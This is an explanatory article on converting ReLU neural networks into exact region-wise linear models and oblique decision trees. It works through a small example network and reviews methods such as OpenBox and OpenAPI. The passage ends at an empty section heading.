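# Rewriting ReLU networks as decision trees and region-wise linear models

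## What does it mean to rewrite a ReLU network?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units are rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The function it computes is continuous and piecewise linear, so its input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Rewriting the network means expressing this function in another form without changing any outputs. That form can be a list of regions with a linear formula for each, or a decision tree whose yes/no tests lead to the right formula.

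Interest in these forms comes mostly from explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It is hard to see from a network's weights why a given input received a given output, whereas linear models and small decision trees are generally considered readable. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) objected that existing interpretation methods were not guaranteed to describe the network's exact behaviour, so they converted the network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) converted networks into trees and called the result "equivalence and not an approximation".

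### Units, patterns and regions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, always in one direction. The input x is a list of numbers, the features. Each hidden layer first multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b; a function of this kind, linear plus a constant, is *affine* (much of the literature says "linear" for both). The layer then applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to every entry separately. The output layer usually performs only the affine step. With two hidden layers the whole network is

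f(x) = W3 ReLU(W2 ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

A classifier has a final step that turns the scores into a class, for instance by checking whether a score is positive. This step does not affect anything discussed below.

Each entry of a hidden layer is one hidden unit, and the number that enters its ReLU is the unit's pre-activation. The unit is *on* if this number is positive and *off* otherwise. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) defines an input's *activation pattern* as a binary vector with one entry per hidden unit, showing whether that unit is on or off. All the inputs that share a pattern make up an *activation region*. Since every input has exactly one pattern, the regions cover the input space without overlapping. A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns, but a pattern is *feasible* only if at least one input produces it. Chu and colleagues call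 a pattern a "configuration", and other papers call regions "polytopes" or "cells".

### Why a fixed pattern gives an affine map on a convex region

ReLU(t) equals 1 · t when the unit is on and 0 · t when it is off. If the states of all units in a layer are known, the ReLU step therefore amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network above becomes

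f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

Every matrix and vector on the right except x is now constant. Multiplying out gives an expression of the form Ax + c, the *local affine map* of the region. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives the property this way, and a product formula gives A and c directly.

The same reasoning shows that each region is convex, meaning that a straight segment between two of its points never leaves it. A first-layer unit is on where its weighted sum w · x + b is positive. These inputs form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, a hyperplane in general. When the states of the first layer are fixed, the pre-activation of each second-layer unit is also an affine function of x, so the state of that unit also selects one side of a flat boundary.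 The same holds for each later layer once the states of the layers before it are fixed. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, and every such intersection is convex.

According to a corollary in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019), one inequality per hidden unit is enough to describe a region. Chu and colleagues get two per unit because their proof allows any piecewise linear activation function, and an inner piece of such a function has two ends. Some of the inequalities are usually redundant. In a rewritten network, the inequalities specify when the formula given by the affine map applies.

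### The example network

A network with two inputs and four hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Its first hidden layer has the pre-activations

z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 2,

and passes on h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2). The second hidden layer has the pre-activations

u1 = h1 + h2 − 1 and u2 = h2 − h1 + 1.

The output is y = ReLU(u1) − ReLU(u2), and the network assigns an input to the positive class when y > 0.

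At the input (3, 1), z1 = 2 and z2 = 2, so h1 and h2 are both 2. Then u1 = 3 and u2 = 1, so all four units are on, y = 3 − 1 = 2, and the class is positive. For every input with this pattern, one can drop the ReLUs and substitute to get u1 = 2x1 − 3 and u2 = 2x2 − 1, so y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 2. This formula also gives 2 at (3, 1).

Four units allow 16 patterns, of which 8 are feasible in the usual sense. Take the pattern with z1 on, z2 on, u1 off and u2 off. With both first-layer units on, u1 is off only if x1 ≤ 1.5, and u2 is off only if x2 ≤ 0.5. The two inputs then add up to at most 2, yet z2 is on only if x1 + x2 > 2. No input meets all these conditions. The feasible patterns, with redundant inequalities left out, are these:

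| z1, z2, u1, u2 | Region | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on, on | x1 > x2, x1 > 1.5, x2 > 0.5 | 2x1 − 2x2 − 2 |
| on, on, on, off | x1 + x2 > 2, x2 ≤ 0.5 | 2x1 − 3 |
| on, on, off, on | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 2, x1 ≤ 1.5 | 1 − 2x2 |
| on, off, on, off | x1 − x2 > 1, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x1 − x2 − 1 |
| on, off, off, on | 0 < x1 − x2 < 1, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x1 − x2 − 1 |
| off, on, on, on | x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 3 | −2 |
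| off, on, off, on | x1 ≤ x2, 2 < x1 + x2 ≤ 3 | 1 − x1 − x2 |
| off, off, off, on | x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | −1 |

The qualifier "in the usual sense" is needed because u1 and u2 are both exactly zero at the input (1, 0), which produces a ninth pattern (on, off, off, off). This pattern occurs only along part of the line x1 − x2 = 1, which has no area. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) exclude such cases by defining regions with strict inequalities. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) count a unit at exactly zero as on and note that the choice is arbitrary. The convention does not affect the network's output, because the ReLU of zero is zero.

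A second complication, which has caused more trouble, is that different activation regions can have the same formula. In the table, the two rows with z1 on, z2 off and opposite states for u1 and u2 share a formula, so the network has eight activation regions but only seven different affine maps. Hanin and Rolnick reserve the term *linear region* for a connected piece of input space on which the formula does not change, and they point out that much of the literature confuses this with an activation region. A linear region can be larger, and it need not be convex. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use and traced minor errors in earlier papers to the confusion. One of their examples, with six hidden units, has seven activation regions (five of them with area) but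 computes a function with just three affine pieces. The number of activation regions depends on how the network is built, so it can overstate the complexity of the function the network computes.

The example network also shows how the second layer depends on the first. Where z1 and z2 are both on, u1 switches at x1 = 1.5. Where only z1 is on, it switches at x1 − x2 = 1, and where only z2 is on, at x1 + x2 = 3. These pieces join into one line with two bends, each on the boundary of a first-layer unit. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes". A single linear test can determine the state of u1 only once the states of z1 and z2 are known. A tree is a natural format for this because its later tests can depend on earlier answers.

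### Decision trees, their splits and their leaves

A decision tree passes an input from a root node to a leaf, which supplies the output. Each internal node on the way applies a test, or *split*, that sends the input down one of two branches. An *axis-aligned split* compares a single feature with a threshold, as in x1 > 3. An *oblique split*, also known as a multivariate split, compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as in x1 − x2 > 1. An axis-aligned split is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* describes axis-aligned trees as cutting the input space into boxes parallel to the axes, and oblique trees as cutting it into general polyhedra.

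*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes axis-aligned splits as easy to interpret and efficient to compute, but adds that they may need a deeper tree to capture complex relationships. Even a deeper axis-aligned tree generally can't copy a ReLU network exactly. A single oblique split reproduces the boundary x1 − x2 = 1, while an axis-aligned tree can only approximate it with a staircase, and no finite staircase matches a slanted line over the whole plane. The boundaries between activation regions are slanted in general, so the exact trees use oblique splits.

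Leaves come in two types as well. A constant leaf, the type most tree methods use, returns the same number for every input that reaches it. A linear leaf applies an affine function to the input. *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (2024) treats the constant leaf as a linear leaf whose coefficients are all zero. A tree needs linear leaves to reproduce the numerical output of a ReLU network, because y usually varies within a region. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) studies trees that combine oblique splits with linear leaves. If only the class matters, constant leaves are enough, provided the tree also tests the sign of y wherever a region contains both classes.

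### Equivalent forms and imitations

The table above is a complete list of regional linear models. To use it, one finds the row whose inequalities the input satisfies and applies that row's formula. A complete list is exact everywhere. In practice, Chu and colleagues record only the regions that contain training examples, and add a region when a new input falls outside the recorded ones. Their list is exact on the data, meaning that it is guaranteed to match the network in every region that contains supplied data, but has no entry for any other region until one is added.

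An equivalent tree holds the same information as a flat list of regions. Its nodes test the states of the hidden units in turn, and each leaf holds a local affine map. Regions on the same branch share their early tests, whereas the list repeats them in the row for each region. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, give a theorem that every feed-forward ReLU network has a multivariate regression tree with the same output at every input.

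A *surrogate* is instead made by fitting a simpler type of model, often a small axis-aligned tree, to the network's outputs on a sample of inputs, a procedure known as distillation. The designer can set the surrogate's size in advance but accepts some error in return. Success is usually measured by *fidelity*, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which surrogate and network agree. Chu and colleagues go too far in arguing that a gap always remains between such a surrogate and the network. In the example network, y is positive exactly when x1 − x2 > 1, as the rows of the table show, so a surrogate with one oblique split could in principle reproduce the class without error. Fitting the surrogate would not prove that it had done so, even if agreement on a sample were high, whereas deriving an equivalent form does prove the match.

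Researchers also use the word "surrogate" differently. Villani and McBurney use it for their exact tree. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) reserve it for a model trained as a stand-in, which they contrast with transforming the network itself. Their usage is clearer because it distinguishes a theorem from an empirical result.

### The question behind the rewriting

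A ReLU network provably has an exact rewritten form, but how useful that form is to a human reader is debatable. Villani and McBurney write that computing the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". Monke and colleagues, who also build exact trees, concede that the results may be too complex to understand, and they use the trees to calculate how much each feature matters. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) argues that oblique trees in general have a related problem, because on most datasets each cut involves so many features that users struggle to reason about the model's decisions.

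The example network partly supports both views. The class depends only on x1 − x2, a rule that is not obvious from the weights but is easy to find in the table. However, the table has only eight rows and two inputs. Chu and colleagues also worked with images of clothing with 784 pixel values each, so each formula and inequality has up to 784 coefficients. This leaves open what a reader gains from rewriting a network in a form that computes the same function.

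## How is the exact linear model of one region computed?

One can compute a local affine map from a single input. Running the input through the network shows which hidden units are on, and this is the activation pattern. Multiplying the weight matrices together, with the units that are off removed, then gives the map for the whole region around that input.

### The product formula

For a fixed pattern, the network with two hidden layers is f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3, where D1 and D2 record which units are on. Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Ax + c, with

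A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

c = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

For deeper networks, A is likewise the product of all the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix after each hidden layer, and c is the sum of the layers' biases, each multiplied by every matrix that comes after it. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* proves the formula for any depth. Chu and colleagues derive a more general version in which each unit has a slope and an intercept for its current linear piece; for a ReLU, the slope is 1 or 0 and the intercept is 0. Monke and colleagues add an extra input that always equals 1 and fold the biases into the weight matrices, so one product gives both A and c.

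In the example network, W1 has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and b1 = (0, −2). W2 has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and b2 = (−1, 1). W3 is the single row (1, −1), and b3 = 0. At the input (3, 1) all four units are on, so D1 and D2 are identity matrices. The product W2 W1 has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and multiplying by W3 gives A = (2, −2). The constant starts from W2 b1 = (−2, −2). Adding b2 gives (−3, −1), and multiplying by W3 gives −3 + 1 = −2. The result is y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 2, the same formula that substitution gave.

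The intermediate products also supply the boundaries of the region. The first layer's pre-activations are x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 2, and those of the second layer, read off from W2 W1 and the constants (−3, −1), are 2x1 − 3 and 2x2 − 1. All four units are on, so the region consists of the inputs with

x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 − 2 > 0, 2x1 − 3 > 0 and 2x2 − 1 > 0.

The second inequality is redundant, because x1 > 1.5 and x2 > 0.5 already imply x1 + x2 > 2.

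At an input such as (2, −1), only z1 and u1 are on, and the zeros in D1 and D2 remove the other units' contributions. This leaves A = (1, −1) and c = −1, so y = x1 − x2 − 1. If every unit in a layer is off, A is zero and the output is constant throughout the region.

We can also compute a feature's coefficient by adding up the contributions of all paths from that feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes the local model this way. For x1 at (3, 1), the four paths contribute 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the coefficient is 2.

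Inside a region, A is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so in practice standard deep-learning software can compute it automatically, and c is then f(x) − Ax. At (3, 1) this gives c = 2 − (2 · 3 − 2 · 1) = −2. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut to linearise part of a network. The shortcut does not give the region's boundaries, which require the same calculation for each hidden unit.

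### How OpenBox collects the regions

OpenBox, the algorithm of Chu and colleagues, applies this calculation to a whole training set. It runs the examples through the network one at a time to find each one's activation pattern. If an earlier example had the same pattern, it skips the example. Otherwise it computes the local affine map and the affine expression for every hidden unit's pre-activation, and stores them as a *local linear classifier* together with the inequalities that bound its region.

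The networks of Chu and colleagues end in a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. The matrix A therefore has one row per class, and they call the entries of a row the *decision features* of that class. They call the coefficients in a bounding inequality *boundary features*. The decision features are meant to explain why an input receives its class, and the boundary features why it belongs to its region. They shorten the second explanation by removing redundant inequalities with an existing method from the optimisation literature.

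For layers of sizes 784, 8, 2 and 2, the formulas from Chu and colleagues give 6,288 multiplications for each example to find the pattern and 15,700 to compute the classifier and its boundaries. Even if each of 8,000 training images had its own region, the total would be about 176 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Chu and colleagues state the complexity as proportional to the number of training examples times the number of features. This estimate leaves out the removal of redundant inequalities and treats the widths of the hidden layers as constants, although the work per region grows with the product of neighbouring widths.

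The list of regions collected this way is exact on the data. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) present an algorithm that instead translates the whole network into regions with linear functions, and they measure how complex the result becomes for networks of different sizes.

### What the OpenBox experiments found

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on three small tasks. One used 20,000 synthetic points with two features. The other two used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. The networks had to tell ankle boots from bags in one and coats from pullovers in the other, each with 8,000 training and 6,000 test images. They trained two networks for each task, an ordinary one and one whose training favoured non-negative, mostly zero weights.

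| Task | Layer sizes | Conceivable patterns | Found, ordinary network | Found, constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 2, 4, 16, 2, 2 | 4,194,304 (2^22) | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 784, 8, 2, 2 | 1,024 (2^10) | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 784, 8, 2, 2 | 1,024 (2^10) | 23 | 18 |

These networks are tiny. The image networks have ten hidden units and about 6,300 weights and biases, but writing out 78 local classifiers takes 78 × 2 × 785, or about 122,000 numbers, not counting boundaries.

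Chu and colleagues attribute the small number of patterns to the dependence of later layers on earlier ones. That cannot be the whole reason, because eight first-layer units with 784 inputs will almost always have linearly independent weights, and then all 256 of their on/off combinations occur somewhere in the input space. The counts of 78 and 23 cover only the regions that the images reached, so they don't indicate how many exist.

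Accuracy was high on the easy tasks. The synthetic network classified 99.9% of its training points correctly. On boots and bags, both networks reached a test accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. On coats and pullovers, the ordinary network reached 86.8%, the constrained one 86.7% and logistic regression 83.9%.

The constrained networks were close to being single linear classifiers. On boots and bags, one region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images. On coats and pullovers, one region held 7,874, and its local classifier was right on 89.4% of them. Chu and colleagues liken this to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network separates out a few difficult images so that a linear rule can classify the rest. Their figures also allow a simpler reading, that a better linear baseline would have closed much of the gap between logistic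 regression and the network on the training data. The local classifier for coats and pullovers would be right on 88% of the training set even if it got all the remaining images wrong, while logistic regression was right on 84.7%.

#### The comparison with LIME

LIME, a widely used method, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on only 600 test images per task because LIME was too slow to process every image within 24 hours. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities on all of them. LIME's values differed from the network's, by a wide margin on coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the code was correct.

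They also measured consistency, using the cosine similarity between the decision features of each image and those of its nearest neighbour. This equals 1 when one list of coefficients is a positive multiple of the other. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half the images and higher than LIME throughout. Two images in the same region must score 1 because they share one classifier. For the other half of the images, the explanation differed from the nearest neighbour's because coefficients can change abruptly across a region boundary.

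A third experiment, called hacking, set the most heavily weighted pixels of an image to zero and measured how much the constrained network's prediction changed. Pixels chosen with OpenBox changed the average probability more, and flipped more labels, than the same number chosen with LIME. The advantage was larger on boots and bags, where most probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, which gave LIME little to fit. This is better evidence of usefulness than the first two comparisons, although OpenBox had access to the network's weights and LIME did not.

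For debugging, Chu and colleagues looked at misclassified images. A coat with a scattered mosaic pattern matched more pullover features than coat features, and a pullover with a white collar and breast matched the features for coats. These explanations are plausible, but they cover four selected cases, and nobody used them to repair a network.

Chu and colleagues called the ordinary network's decision features for coats and pullovers "cluttered". The constrained network was almost as accurate, and its features highlighted collars and shoulders. The descriptions of both networks were equally exact, so the constrained network's features were easier to read because of how the researchers trained it.

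### Regions with hardly any data

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, applied the same formula to somewhat larger networks and developed checks on the regions they found. They call the result a set of local linear models and, like OpenBox, record only the regions that training examples reach. The number of regions varied enormously:

| Data | Examples × features | Hidden layers | Local models | Regions with one example or one class |
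|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave | 2,000 × 1 | 4 of 40 units | 64 | not given |
| Concentric circles | 2,000 × 2 | 4 of 40 units | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 506 × 13 | 2 of 20 units | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | 9,871 × 35 | 4 of 40 units | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The training set for the credit data had about 7,900 examples, so there was almost one region per example. Sudjianto and colleagues call regions with so few examples a sign of overparameterisation and doubt that their linear models are reliable. The coefficients still describe the network exactly, but one example is too little data to show whether the slopes in its region reflect any real pattern.

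Their second check applies each local model to the entire training set and measures AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the largest region of the circles data, with 62 training points, the local model had an AUC of 0.74 inside its region and 0.50 across all the data, as expected when each model covers a short stretch of a circular boundary. On the credit data, several of the largest models did better across the whole set than in their own regions, and they had similar coefficients. A network with thousands of regions can therefore still be nearly linear, and merging similar regions reduced the credit models to a single logistic regression. *REALM* (2026) also treats exact regions as too fine-grained to interpret directly and merges them into a few approximate ones.

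Sudjianto and colleagues summarise the coefficients by plotting each feature's slope in the regions with the most training examples. They also define a joint importance score for each feature. The score sums the feature's squared coefficients over the regions, weighted by the number of training examples in each, and divides by the same sum for all features and the constants. If a feature's coefficient is positive in every feasible region, the output never falls as the feature rises, because the function is continuous. A list of only the regions that contain training data can't establish this for all inputs, but it can reveal a violation.

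A case study on home loans used the plots to check whether a network agreed with what lenders expect. The network had 55 input features and two hidden layers of five units each. Its training data fell into 62 regions, 14 of which contained only one example or examples of only one class. A higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, and a larger loan relative to the value of the house raised it. Regulated lenders have to show that a model's effects make business sense, and the local models made that check possible for a network this small.

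### Recovering the linear model from queries

OpenBox needs the network's weights, which companies that offer a model as an online service usually keep secret. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, showed that class probabilities are enough to recover a region's linear model. Their method, OpenAPI, works because the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is an affine function of the input within a region. With d features, this function has d unknown coefficients and an unknown constant. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries at suitable points determine these unknowns if all the points fall in the same region.

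Someone who sees only the outputs does not know where the region ends. Suppose one can query y in the example network but can't see the weights. The inputs (3, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 0) return 2, 4 and 3, and solving three equations gives y = 2x1 − x2 − 3. This is wrong because (3, 0) lies in a different region, but the solution doesn't reveal the mistake. A fourth query at (4, 2) would reveal it by returning 2 instead of the predicted 3, but a query at (4, 0) would not, since it returns 5 as predicted.

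OpenAPI therefore uses d + 2 equations and draws its query points at random from a small cube around the input. Cong and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any common solution to the equations is the correct model for every point sampled. If there is no solution, the method halves the edge of the cube and draws new points. Coincidences like the one at (4, 0) have probability zero because the points are drawn at random.

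They tested OpenAPI on networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and ten classes, and used OpenBox to compute the correct answers. On 1,000 test images each from Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits), OpenAPI came closer to those answers than the versions of LIME and the other query-based methods they tried. It needed an average of 10.3 rounds per clothing image and 10.8 per digit. Each round uses 785 new queries, so explaining one clothing image takes about 8,000 queries on average. By the tenth round, the cube's edge is about 1/500 of its initial length, which suggests that the nearest boundary is often very close to the image.

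The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. When a class probability is extremely close to 1, nearby inputs give almost identical outputs, and rounding errors can be larger than the differences the equations depend on. Very small cubes also make the equations hard to solve accurately. A service that returned rounded probabilities would make both problems worse. The method would not work with a service that returned only the predicted class, though *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses the same local linearity to attack networks that reveal only labels.

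### What a coefficient does and does not say

At (3, 1), the coefficient of x2 is −2, so raising x2 slightly lowers y by twice as much. This relationship is exact, but only inside the region. If x2 falls to 0, the formula predicts y = 4, but the network returns 3 because the input crosses a boundary at x2 = 0.5. Below that boundary, the coefficient of x2 is zero, but x2 still matters because the class depends on x1 − x2 across the whole input space.

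The size of a coefficient also depends on the units of its feature. Writing a loan-to-value ratio as 80 per cent instead of 0.8 divides its coefficient by 100 without changing any prediction, and divides its unnormalised share of the joint importance score by 10,000. Comparing coefficients across features therefore makes sense only when the features share a scale. Pixels already do, but credit scores and loan-to-value ratios must be rescaled first.

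Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the coefficients of each class arbitrarily. The differences between rows of A therefore have a fixed meaning, but a single row, which Chu and colleagues read as the decision features of one class, does not. Cong and colleagues define the decision features of a class as the average difference between its row and each of the others.

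Lim and colleagues also object that a region's model adds together paths that have opposite effects. In the example network, one of the four paths from x1 lowers y at (3, 1) while the other three raise it, but the coefficient of 2 shows only their combined effect. Lim and colleagues prefer to explain a prediction through selected paths, which can show more of the internal computation. However, the selected paths alone don't generally add up to the network's output, so this approach loses the exactness that motivated the calculation.

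The local affine map's most serious omission is why an input lies in its region. At (0, 1), x1 ≤ x2 keeps the first unit of the first layer off, and x1 + x2 ≤ 2 keeps the second off. With both units off, the map is y = −1 and both coefficients are zero. A reader who sees only this map could conclude that neither feature matters, because it leaves out the region boundaries that explain the output.

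Chu and colleagues include boundary features for this reason, but they examined them only in the constrained networks and judged from pictures that they were easy to understand, without testing other readers. In their results for boots and bags, they mention an eleventh unit in a layer they describe as having eight, so either the labels or the stated layer sizes are wrong. For coats and pullovers, they list four boundaries for the largest region. The network has ten hidden units, and a full account of one prediction in that region requires a linear classifier and four inequalities, each with up to 784 coefficients.

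## How is a whole network turned into an equivalent tree?

The whole network becomes a binary tree with one level per hidden unit. Each level branches on both possible states of its unit, whereas a single input produces only one of them. Each path from the root to a leaf corresponds to one activation pattern, and the leaf holds the affine map for that pattern.

### The algorithm

The conversion needs only the weights and biases. It goes through the hidden units one layer at a time:

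1. The pre-activations of the first layer are already affine functions of the input. The root tests whether the first of them is positive. The "yes" branch means that the unit is on, and the "no" branch that it is off.
2. Both branches test the second unit of the layer, the four resulting branches test the third, and so on to the end of the layer.
3. Each branch now has a known state for every unit in the layer, which gives the diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. If the layer's pre-activations on this branch are Px + q, those of the next layer are WDPx + WDq + b, where W and b are the next layer's weights and biases. These expressions supply the next layer's tests.
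4. After the last hidden layer, the same formula with the output layer's weights and biases gives Ax + c, which becomes the leaf.

Units within a layer can be tested in any order because they do not feed into one another, but the order of the layers matters because a unit's pre-activation depends on which units in earlier layers are on. D and the tests built from it therefore differ between branches.

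The tree is exact by induction. If the test results so far match the true states of the earlier units, the next test evaluates the true pre-activation, so its result is also correct. Every input therefore reaches the leaf for its activation pattern. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm of this kind for regression and binary classification. It turns a network with n neurons into an oblique tree of depth n.

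### The tree of the example network

The example network has four hidden units, so its tree has four levels of tests. The root tests whether z1 = x1 − x2 is positive. Both nodes on the second level test whether z2 = x1 + x2 − 2 is positive. Four branches leave the second level, and each has its own expressions in x1 and x2 for u1 = h1 + h2 − 1 and u2 = h2 − h1 + 1. For example, when z1 is positive and z2 is not, h1 is x1 − x2 and h2 is 0, so u1 is x1 − x2 − 1.

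The table gives the rest of the tree. Its last four columns hold the leaves. No input reaches the leaves in parentheses, except some inputs that lie on a single line.

| z1, z2 | Test for u1 | Test for u2 | Both on | Only u1 on | Only u2 on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2x1 − 3 > 0 | 2x2 − 1 > 0 | 2x1 − 2x2 − 2 | 2x1 − 3 | 1 − 2x2 | (0) |
| on, off | x1 − x2 − 1 > 0 | 1 − x1 + x2 > 0 | (2x1 − 2x2 − 2) | x1 − x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 − 1 | (0) |
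| off, on | x1 + x2 − 3 > 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 | −2 | (x1 + x2 − 3) | 1 − x1 − x2 | (0) |
| off, off | −1 > 0 | 1 > 0 | (−2) | (−1) | −1 | (0) |

The tree tests u2 twice, once after each answer to the test for u1. The levels therefore have 1, 2, 4 and 8 tests, for a total of 15 tests and 16 leaves.

Half of the leaves are unreachable. In the last row, both pre-activations are constants, so their tests always have the same answer. In the third row, z2 is on only where x1 + x2 > 2, so u2 = x1 + x2 − 1 can't be off. Wherever one answer is impossible, one can delete the test and connect its parent directly to the branch that remains. This leaves 7 tests and 8 leaves:

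```
x1 − x2 > 0?
  yes: x1 + x2 > 2?
    yes: x1 > 1.5?
      yes: x2 > 0.5?
        yes: y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 2
        no:  y = 2x1 − 3
      no:  y = 1 − 2x2
    no:  x1 − x2 > 1?
      yes: y = x1 − x2 − 1
      no:  y = x1 − x2 − 1
  no:  x1 + x2 > 2?
    yes: x1 + x2 > 3?
      yes: y = −2
      no:  y = 1 − x1 − x2
    no:  y = −1
```

The input (3, 1) passes the first four tests and reaches the formula 2x1 − 2x2 − 2, which gives 2, the same value as the network. The input (0, 1) fails its first two tests and reaches −1. The path this input takes gives the two inequalities that the local affine map does not include.

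### Detecting impossible branches

In two dimensions, one can find the impossible branches by inspection. In general, a computer can find them with a *linear program*, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities and can be solved efficiently. The program for a branch maximises a number t, where the pre-activation of every unit that is on must be at least t and that of every unit that is off must be at most −t. An upper limit of 1 on t ensures that a maximum exists. If the largest t is positive, the branch contains a region with area. If it is zero or negative, one can remove the branch. When a pre-activation is constant, its sign decides the test, so no program is needed.

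Take the branch of the example network with z1 and z2 on and u1 and u2 off. The conditions are

x1 − x2 ≥ t, x1 + x2 − 2 ≥ t, 3 − 2x1 ≥ t and 1 − 2x2 ≥ t.

Adding twice the second condition to the third and fourth gives 0 ≥ 4t, so t cannot be positive and the branch is removed. If u1 is on instead, the third condition becomes 2x1 − 3 ≥ t. The point (3, 0) then satisfies all four conditions with t = 1, so that branch stays in the tree.

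Building the full tree first and then removing the branches that no input can reach is wasteful. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) work downwards from the root and create a split only if inputs exist on both sides of it. They treat a unit as off when its input is ≤ 0, so in the example network their rule would also keep the branch that contains only points on the line x1 − x2 = 1, giving 8 tests and 9 leaves. The extra leaf is harmless because the formula for the neighbouring region gives the same output on that line.

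Removing an impossible branch can't change the function, since no input takes it. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) lists this as a formal property of its *typed affine decision structures*, which have linear inequalities as tests and affine functions as leaves. These structures can also be acyclic graphs, where several branches lead to the same node. In the example network, the two leaves with the formula x1 − x2 − 1 could be merged, which would make the test above them unnecessary.

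### From scores to classes

The class in the example network depends on the sign of y. In the cleaned tree above, only the leaf y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 2 covers both classes, so it needs an extra test, x1 − x2 > 1. The tree for the class then has 8 tests and 9 constant leaves. The test x1 − x2 > 1 would be enough by itself to determine the class, but the algorithm reproduces the network's units one by one and doesn't search for a shorter tree.

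A network with several output classes usually picks the class with the largest score, an operation called *argmax*. Within a region, each score is an affine function of the input, so the difference between any two scores is too. Testing whether score i exceeds score j is therefore another oblique split, and enough of these splits below a leaf determine the class.

*Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) applies this conversion to networks that choose the treatment with the best predicted outcome. Its proof adds one comparison for every pair of treatments, so a network with N hidden units and K treatments becomes a tree of depth N + K(K − 1)/2. With ten treatments, the comparisons add 45 levels, but nine would be enough if each test compared the best score so far with the next one.

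Chang and colleagues add a comparison only where more than one class can win. Their worked example has two inputs and one hidden unit, which outputs the second input, x2, when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The three class scores are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x2). The root tests whether x2 > 0. If not, class 1 wins. If so, a second test gives class 1 up to x2 = 0.001 and class 3 above it. Two of the three leaves give class 1, so here too a single test would have been enough. Chang and colleagues call their trees "soft" because each node applies a smooth function to its weighted sum, but they then compare the result with 0.5, which makes every test an ordinary oblique split.

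### EC-DT and its approximate companion

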